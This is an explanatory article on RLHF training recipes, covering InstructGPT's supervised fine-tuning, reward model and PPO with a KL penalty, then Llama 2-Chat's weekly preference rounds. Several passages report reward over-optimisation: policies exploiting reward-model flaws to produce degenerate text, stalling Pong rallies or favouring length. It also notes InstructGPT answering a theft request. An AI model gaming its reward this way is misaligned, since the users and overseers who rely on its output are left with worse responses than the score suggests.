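# RLHF from InstructGPT to later open models: how the training recipes converged and diverged

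## The parts of an RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games and later applied it to text. It became the standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant after OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT's three training stages: imitation of example responses, training of a reward model, and reinforcement learning against it. Developers of open models have since dropped some of these stages, repeated others and added new ones, but they use mostly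 the same parts.

### From base model to supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, on a very large body of text. It continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops. The two models differ because of post-training,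 which covers everything developers do after the base model is finished.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers gather prompts with example responses, written by people or by other models, and train the base model to predict those responses token by token. This works well as a start, but it has some built-in weaknesses, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives as its reason for looking further. The training objective doesn't distinguish between an important error, such as an invented fact, and a slightly unusual choice of word. It also pushes the model towards every example in the dataset, including the bad ones. And imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

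### Preference pairs and the reward model

Judging a response is often easier than writing one. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Labellers could score each response instead, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their work on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the model's changing output.

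Comparisons are noisy too. On one subset of the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels cannot predict all of them, because people disagree about which summary is better.

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers commonly build it from the SFT model by replacing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a score. To connect scores with labels they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving ratings from pairwise contests. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is

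$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the rewards are 2.0 and 0.8. The gap is 1.2, $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, and 1 divided by 1.30 is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that the labeller picks the first response. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.4 gives 92%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

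Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the labellers' choices. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.26 if the labeller picked the first response and 1.46 if the labeller picked the second, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a correct prediction.

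The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores from two separately trained reward models are not comparable. Developers pick a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

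### The policy, the reference model and PPO

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, and its action is a complete response to a prompt. It receives one reward, after the response is complete. The reference model is a fixed copy, usually of the SFT model, that developers use to measure how far the policy has moved. The policy and the reference model are typically identical when training starts.

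InstructGPT updated its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In rough outline, each round of PPO on a language model begins with the policy writing responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scoring them. Another network, the value function, estimates at each point in a response how much reward to expect. PPO uses these estimates to calculate an advantage for each token, which is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. It then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. After several passes over the batch, it discards the responses and samples new ones from the updated policy.

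Making several passes over one batch reduces the sampling needed, but it can push the policy too far because of a few lucky responses. PPO limits this by clipping the objective, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the batch was sampled, pushing it further in the favourable direction no longer improves the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. They reported an average of 0.82 with clipping at 20% and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average is negative because of a single task, and the networks were far smaller than language models, so the results are better evidence for limiting each update in general than for any particular setting.

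PPO takes a lot of compute because it needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. In the 2020 summarisation work, the policy, reward model and value function were all the same size, and reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter version took about 320 GPU-days. Several later recipes reduce the compute needed by removing one or more of these networks.

### The KL-penalised objective

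Clipping restrains the policy within a single batch, but small permitted steps can still add up over thousands of batches. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the reference model. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

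The expectation runs over prompts $x$ and responses $y$ that the policy generates. The logarithm compares the probability of the response under the two models. It is zero where they agree and positive where the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. Its average over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, hence the name KL penalty. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence relative to the reward. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model nearer its starting point, leaving less room to increase the reward.

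Take β = 0.02 and two responses to the same prompt. The first has a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 30, so it nets 2.0 − 0.02 × 30 = 1.4. The second has a reward of only 1.6 but a log-ratio of 5, so it nets 1.6 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.5. The second wins, although the reward model prefers the first. With β = 0.01 the net scores would be 1.7 and 1.55 and the order would flip. (The crossing point is β = 0.016.)

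Long responses can receive a large penalty even when the policy has changed only slightly at each token, because log-ratios add up over tokens. A total log-ratio of 30 means that the policy is about ten trillion times more likely than the reference model to write that exact response. If that total is spread evenly over 300 tokens, each token has a log-ratio of 0.1 and is only about 10% more likely than under the reference model.

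The objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues give for a known reward function. The best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal result of training is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward, and a smaller β makes reward change those probabilities more. A response that the reference model would never produce stays at probability zero whatever its reward. There are too many possible responses to compute this policy by listing them all, so algorithms such as PPO only approximate it.

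### Over-optimisation and on-policy data

The policy needs a penalty mostly because the reward is an imperfect measure of what people like. When Ziegler and colleagues ran their method without one on a task where a classifier rewarded cheerful continuations of stories, the output degenerated into strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Nothing in that reward required the text to make sense. The penalty adds that requirement indirectly, by tying the policy to a model that already writes coherent English. It also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

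Reward over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps gaining reward while its responses get worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this by training policies against one reward model under penalties of different strengths and asking labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

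Tests of the reward model revealed one of the flaws that a policy could exploit. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, other people recognised the improvement 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time. Optimising a policy hard against such a model can therefore favour longer summaries for reasons that have little to do with quality.

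The trouble grows as the policy moves away from the responses that labellers have compared, so it matters whether those responses are on-policy, meaning sampled from the model in training rather than from people, other models or much older versions. PPO always learns from on-policy responses, but the preference pairs used to train the reward model can come from any source, and a developer has to decide whether to pay for fresh ones as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues found that reward models trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training could lead to strange behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless repetitive rallies.

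The early evidence for language was more mixed. Ziegler and colleagues compared labels gathered throughout training with labels gathered only at the start. The two worked equally well for adjusting the style of a story, which the researchers suspected was because the style tasks needed very little data. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on labels gathered throughout (the paper gives the figure as 71% in one place and 64% in another). The researchers also found continuous collection hard to run, since poor labels could enter training before anyone noticed them, and recommended collecting labels in batches between training runs.

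### Three precursors

Three earlier papers developed InstructGPT's method. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using PPO and a KL penalty taken from earlier work. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its stories, but the summarisers trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source, apparently because labellers could check copied text quickly and rewarded it. In response, Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 used larger models, started from a supervised model, collected labels in batches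 and supervised the labellers much more closely. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still used the same task, summarising Reddit posts, to test a new algorithm against PPO.

### Comparing recipes

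Outsiders can examine a recipe only as closely as the developer's releases allow. An open-weight model comes with its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it and train it further, but they have to rely on the developer's report to learn how it was made. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so other researchers can repeat a training stage or leave one out. Developers do not always make this distinction when they call a model "open".

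Most of the differences between recipes fall under five points of comparison. The first is the base model, because it can hide the effect of everything else. Lambert holds that it determines the vast majority of a final model's potential, but he also reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by revising the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Since the base model and the post-training can both affect scores, a better score from a different base model proves little about the recipe.

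Data volumes are hard to compare because some developers count prompts and others count pairs, and a labeller who ranks four responses to one prompt produces six pairs. The reward signal may come from human labels, another language model's verdicts or a program that checks the answer. Some developers collect data and train once, while others run further rounds with new responses from the improved model. Recipes also differ in whether they use KL regularisation to tie the policy to a reference model, which model they use as the reference, and how strong they make the tie.

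## InstructGPT (2022): the three-stage recipe

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model that continues the text it is given and that OpenAI sold access to through an API. GPT-3 often treated an instruction as the start of a document. One of the paper's hand-picked prompts asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same recipe to GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, which let them compare the effect of the training with the effect of size.

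### Labellers and prompts

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, wrote the example responses and ranked the models' outputs. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings. Labellers could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about as often as the researchers had in the earlier summarisation work.

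Suitable prompts were scarce at first because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the labellers wrote the first ones themselves. They wrote three kinds: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on the uses customers had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on this material and put it on its Playground, a web page for trying out models, in January 2021. Customers' prompts from the Playground then supplied most of the data for the later stages. The researchers removed personal information and near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each customer, and split the data by customer so that no customer in the test set had contributed to training.

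| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT total overstates the number of distinct tasks. When a labeller wrote one instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several training items from it by changing which examples appeared in the prompt. Most demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for the labellers' own prompts. Lambert notes in *Training Overview*, a chapter of his book, that the paper does not document whether the PPO prompts had already been used in another stage.

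The customers' prompts were mostly open-ended. Writing tasks made up 45.6% of them, brainstorming 11.2%, and classification only 3.5%. More than 96% of the dataset was in English.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT models trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. They began to overfit after one epoch, as measured by their loss on held-out demonstrations, but further epochs kept improving both their reward-model scores and people's ratings. This is probably because the loss measures only how well a model predicts the labeller's exact wording, and a good response can use quite different words. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT models by reward-model score, which they had found to predict human preferences better than the loss did.

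These 16-epoch models served as the baseline in the evaluations, but PPO started from a separate set of models. The researchers trained that set for only two epochs on the demonstrations, mixing in 10% text from GPT-3's original training data. They had tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% of such text. The 10% mix did somewhat better, but the choice had little effect on the final results.

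### From rankings to a reward model

For each prompt in the reward-model set, a labeller rated between 4 and 9 responses individually and then ranked them, with ties allowed. A ranking of $K$ responses implies a preference for every possible pair, and the number of pairs is

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. Ranking saves labour because a labeller reads nine responses once instead of judging 36 separate pairs.

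The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, however. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model could update on the same response up to eight times during one pass, and it overfitted. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, the loss compares those nine scores in all 36 combinations, and the result contributes to one update. This also saves compute, since the network processes nine responses rather than reprocessing them for every pair. The loss is

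$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y_w$ is the response the labeller ranked higher, $y_l$ the one ranked lower, and $\sigma$ the Bradley–Terry function that turns a reward gap into a probability. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, and training stopped after one epoch because a second quickly led to overfitting.

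A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the responses of all three policies, including the one with 175 billion. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, which was a problem because PPO's value function started as a copy of the reward model. Running both at 175 billion parameters would also have required much more compute. In preliminary tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward model produced equally strong policies.

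The researchers tested whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular labellers by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The model predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the model had learned preferences common to the whole pool, although the same hiring process had selected all five groups.

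### PPO with two restraints

In the third stage, the policy generated 256,000 responses to roughly 31,000 customer prompts, about eight per prompt. PPO made one pass over each batch of 512 responses, with a clip ratio of 0.2.

Equation 2 in the paper gives the full objective. In the notation of the previous section, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\, \log \pi(z) \right]$$

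The first expectation is the standard KL-penalised reward. The reward model stays fixed while PPO adjusts the policy $\pi$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the two-epoch model that PPO started from.

The second expectation is over passages $z$ from the text on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3, and $\log \pi(z)$ is the log-probability that the policy assigns to a passage. This term therefore keeps training the policy on next-token prediction while the rest of the objective trains the policy to score higher on the reward model. The paper calls models trained with this term PPO-ptx and those trained without it ($\gamma = 0$) PPO. "InstructGPT" refers to PPO-ptx unless the paper specifies otherwise.

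An appendix gives the two coefficients as $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. Their sizes are not comparable because $\beta$ multiplies a log-ratio over a response, while $\gamma$ multiplies the gradients from ordinary text.

The training code applies the KL penalty to each token, while the reward model scores the whole response. Suppose the policy gives the next token a probability of 30% and the reference model gives it 10%. The log of the ratio is about 1.1, and multiplying by the KL coefficient of 0.02 gives a deduction of 0.022. Per-token penalties let PPO's advantage estimates reflect where in a response the policy departed from the reference model.

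The pretraining term roughly doubled the training time because the policy processed eight pretraining examples for every response it generated. With four examples per response, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, models from preliminary runs received better human ratings, but training took several times as long.

### What labellers preferred

For the main evaluation, labellers compared responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. The labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

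That result shows how well the responses suited the labellers, not that the small model was more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the small InstructGPT scored 55.9% and the large GPT-3 scored 79.1%, both with worked examples in the prompt.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 did better with a "few-shot" prefix, which is text containing examples that prompt the model to follow instructions. Two of the researchers held a competition to write the best prefix, and labellers still preferred InstructGPT to the prefixed GPT-3 71% of the time (±4 points).

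Both percentages measure the combined effect of all three stages. The win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, 73.4% (±2), better indicates what the reward model and PPO contributed. It still doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because PPO-ptx drew on more than 33,000 ranked prompts that the SFT model wasn't trained on. An experiment that gave SFT an equal amount of extra labelling could have separated the effect of PPO from the effect of more data.

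The researchers checked two ways the evaluation might have favoured their own models. The test prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT, so the researchers ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. The researchers also hired new labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers, and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. But they came from the same two suppliers, so their ratings are weak evidence of what a broader public would prefer.

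To compare sources of training data, the researchers also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language-processing tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did worse than the SFT baseline, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers attributed this to public datasets favouring tasks with answers that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' use, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

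### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On tasks such as summarisation, where a response should use only information from the prompt, labellers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. These figures combine results from the three model sizes.

The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is less consistent. The researchers write in the paper's introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section, where they use human ratings, they call the improvements "small but significant". The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had exaggerated the PPO models' gains.

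Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instructions in the prompt. The researchers had the models continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of openings that can lead to offensive text. When asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the models had nearly equal average scores from an automatic toxicity detector, 0.234 for the largest InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3. Training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When told to use biased and offensive language, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3.

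InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on measures of bias. The researchers used Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of paired sentences that differ in a detail such as the gender of a mechanic, and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two versions. They reported this as entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and falls as the model favours one version. On Winogender, the largest models had nearly equal entropy, at 0.737 for InstructGPT and 0.735 for GPT-3. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's entropy fell to 0.696 while GPT-3's rose to 0.796. By this measure, InstructGPT was more biased than GPT-3 when given that instruction, but the measure counts any firm preference between the sentences as bias, whether or not it follows a stereotype.

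InstructGPT also had some new faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly responsible, since they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. The model also tended to accept false premises, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it suggested several possible reasons.

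### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some other tasks. The paper calls this an "alignment tax", the capability lost by making a model behave as its users want. OpenAI's release announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), explains that developers are less likely to adopt an alignment method that harms performance on tasks people care about.

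The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks. The prompts included worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP's questions often require arithmetic.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
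| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO alone lost nearly 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation, and it surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Labellers liked its responses about as much as those of plain PPO. PPO-ptx recovered less when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and PPO-ptx scored 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so it had already lost nearly as much before any reinforcement learning.

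A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, although it seems a simpler remedy than the pretraining term because the penalty already holds the policy near an earlier model. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by removing the pretraining term and raising β in steps up to 2.0, 100 times the usual value, which sharply reduced the reward. The reference model in these runs was the original GPT-3, so ability lost during SFT does not explain the incomplete recovery. With the pretraining term, values of γ of 20 or more restored the scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

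The difference probably comes from the text each term is applied to. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the policy's responses to customers' prompts. It has no direct effect on how the policy handles a passage about population statistics or a French sentence if the prompts contain few of either. The pretraining term covers a broad sample of GPT-3's original text, so it corrects losses of ability well outside what customers ask for. The researchers similarly concluded that the distribution of the pretraining data was critical to preserving the base model's abilities.

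The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining term. Human ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. The term's protection also weakened with longer training. When the researchers doubled the length of training for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. They also warned that training on raw internet text could bring back some of the behaviour that the other stages were meant to remove.

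In *Regularization*, another chapter of his book, Lambert reviews later experiments, from 2025 and 2026, in which models forgot less when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning than by SFT. One proposed reason is that a policy learning from its own responses tends to settle on solutions close to where it started. In InstructGPT, by contrast, plain PPO did worse than SFT on three of the four benchmarks above. The results don't necessarily conflict, because InstructGPT's PPO models had also gone through a supervised stage and were optimising an imperfect reward model, but they suggest that the tax was partly a product of this particular setup. Few later developers copied the remedy of adding pretraining gradients. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert groups these gradients with techniques that mostly stabilised one setup and then disappeared from the next generation of models.

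### Compute

The three stages took far less compute than training the base model. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day) and PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Together, the two fine-tuning runs used about 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3. The fine-tuning figures exclude the reward model and the many trial runs, but the researchers say the whole project, including data collection, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

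OpenAI concluded from these numbers that, for the tasks its customers cared about, spending more on alignment was at that time a better investment than training larger models. It also suggested that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that customers found hard to draw out. The procedure's small share of compute is consistent with that view, as is GPT-3's improvement when given only a good prefix. Neither proves it, since a small amount of well-chosen training can also teach something new.

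### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned with a specific group of people working under specific instructions, rather than with human values in general. They identify several influences on that alignment.

The labellers, who wrote the demonstrations and compared the model's outputs, were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Most comparisons were labelled by only one person because of cost, so the dataset seldom recorded where labellers disagreed.

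The researchers shaped the labellers' choices by writing the instructions and settling difficult cases. During training they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order in the final evaluations because they ultimately cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. They also left for later work the question of when a model should refuse a request. With helpfulness put first in training and no rule for refusals, InstructGPT answered a question about how to steal from a grocery store with several suggestions, including switching the bar codes on products.

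OpenAI's customers determined which tasks appeared, and they were not representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. A customer's interests can also differ from those of the people who use its product, and the paper gives the example of a company that wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform.

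Even if the labellers are representative, their average preference may be the wrong target when a response mainly affects a minority. The researchers suggest giving more weight to labellers from that minority in such cases, but a single reward model trained on pooled comparisons cannot do this. They propose models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, but acknowledge that somebody would still have to decide which groups to include.

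### Repeated rounds and the deployed models

The paper allows the second and third stages to be repeated. Labellers would compare responses from the latest policy, those comparisons would be used to train a new reward model, and PPO would train a new policy against it. Most of the comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from PPO policies. The reward model therefore had to score many responses of a kind that was rare in its training data, which makes over-optimisation more likely. The paper includes no experiment on how much additional rounds would have helped. Meta later organised its work on Llama 2-Chat around repeated rounds of comparison collection.

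OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API on 27 January 2022, after more than a year of beta testing. The deployed models differed slightly from those in the paper. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had trained them on the same human feedback using a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication.

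## Llama 2-Chat (2023): human preferences collected in rounds

Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves can help keep the reward model's training data similar to the outputs it scores. A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described this process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They updated the reward model and the policy weekly with fresh human feedback. Reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. They also reported that the training improved results on almost all the language benchmarks they tried, whereas InstructGPT had shown an alignment tax.

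Anthropic's researchers collected preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains. For harmlessness, they asked crowdworkers to "red team" the model by writing prompts likely to draw out harmful responses. By Meta's count, Anthropic released 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons. Meta used Anthropic's weekly schedule, its division into two kinds of data and some of its comparisons to build Llama 2-Chat, the assistant Meta released in July 2023.

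### Base models and demonstrations

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes base models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. The largest scored 68.9 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its score on the HumanEval programming problems was much lower than GPT-3.5's, at 29.9 against 48.1. It beat every other open base model that Meta tested, so Llama 2-Chat's lead over other open assistants reflects a better base model as well as the training recipe.

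The team began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction datasets but found that many lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. Results improved notably when the team set aside millions of these examples and used a much smaller number written by its own contractors. It stopped collecting at 27,540 examples, about twice InstructGPT's 12,725.

The team stopped collecting demonstrations because, in a manual check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as those annotators had written. More demonstrations seemed likely to add little, so the researchers moved their annotation effort to comparisons. Touvron and colleagues also argue more generally that the skill of the best annotators limits how well a model trained on demonstrations can write, but people can still choose the better of two responses when they could not have written either. This is plausible,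 but the paper includes no experiment comparing the two methods on the same budget.

### 1.4 million comparisons

An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose one, then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other (the last option also covered "unsure"). The two responses came from different versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). Meta used pairs instead of rankings like InstructGPT's, mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts.

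Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way. InstructGPT's 33,207 ranking tasks implied roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, so Meta had between 1.2 and 7 times as many pairs, but its annotators made about 43 times as many separate judgements. The 43-fold ratio probably better reflects the difference in human effort, although ranking nine responses takes longer than choosing between two.

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as it hired more annotators and they became faster. The last four batches make up 55% of the total. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones and longer conversations. Over the same period the models improved, so annotators were often choosing between two good responses. The share of "negligibly better" ratings therefore rose sharply, and a typical comparison gave a weaker signal.

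Annotators working on safety also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The researchers excluded from the reward model's training data every case in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer response.

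### Two reward models

Bai and colleagues had found that helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict. A single reward model has to identify adversarial prompts as well as the better response, so Meta trained one model for helpfulness and another for safety. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would contain the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model that lacked some of that knowledge might have favoured invented facts because it could not detect that they were false.

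InstructGPT's loss treats every preference alike, whether the labeller thought one response far better or barely better. Meta used the strength ratings by subtracting a margin $m$ from the reward gap:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The team tested two versions of the margin. The smaller version used 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the reward gap is 1.2, the loss without a margin is 0.26. Subtracting a margin of 1 leaves a gap of 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.60. Training therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart when annotators saw a large difference.

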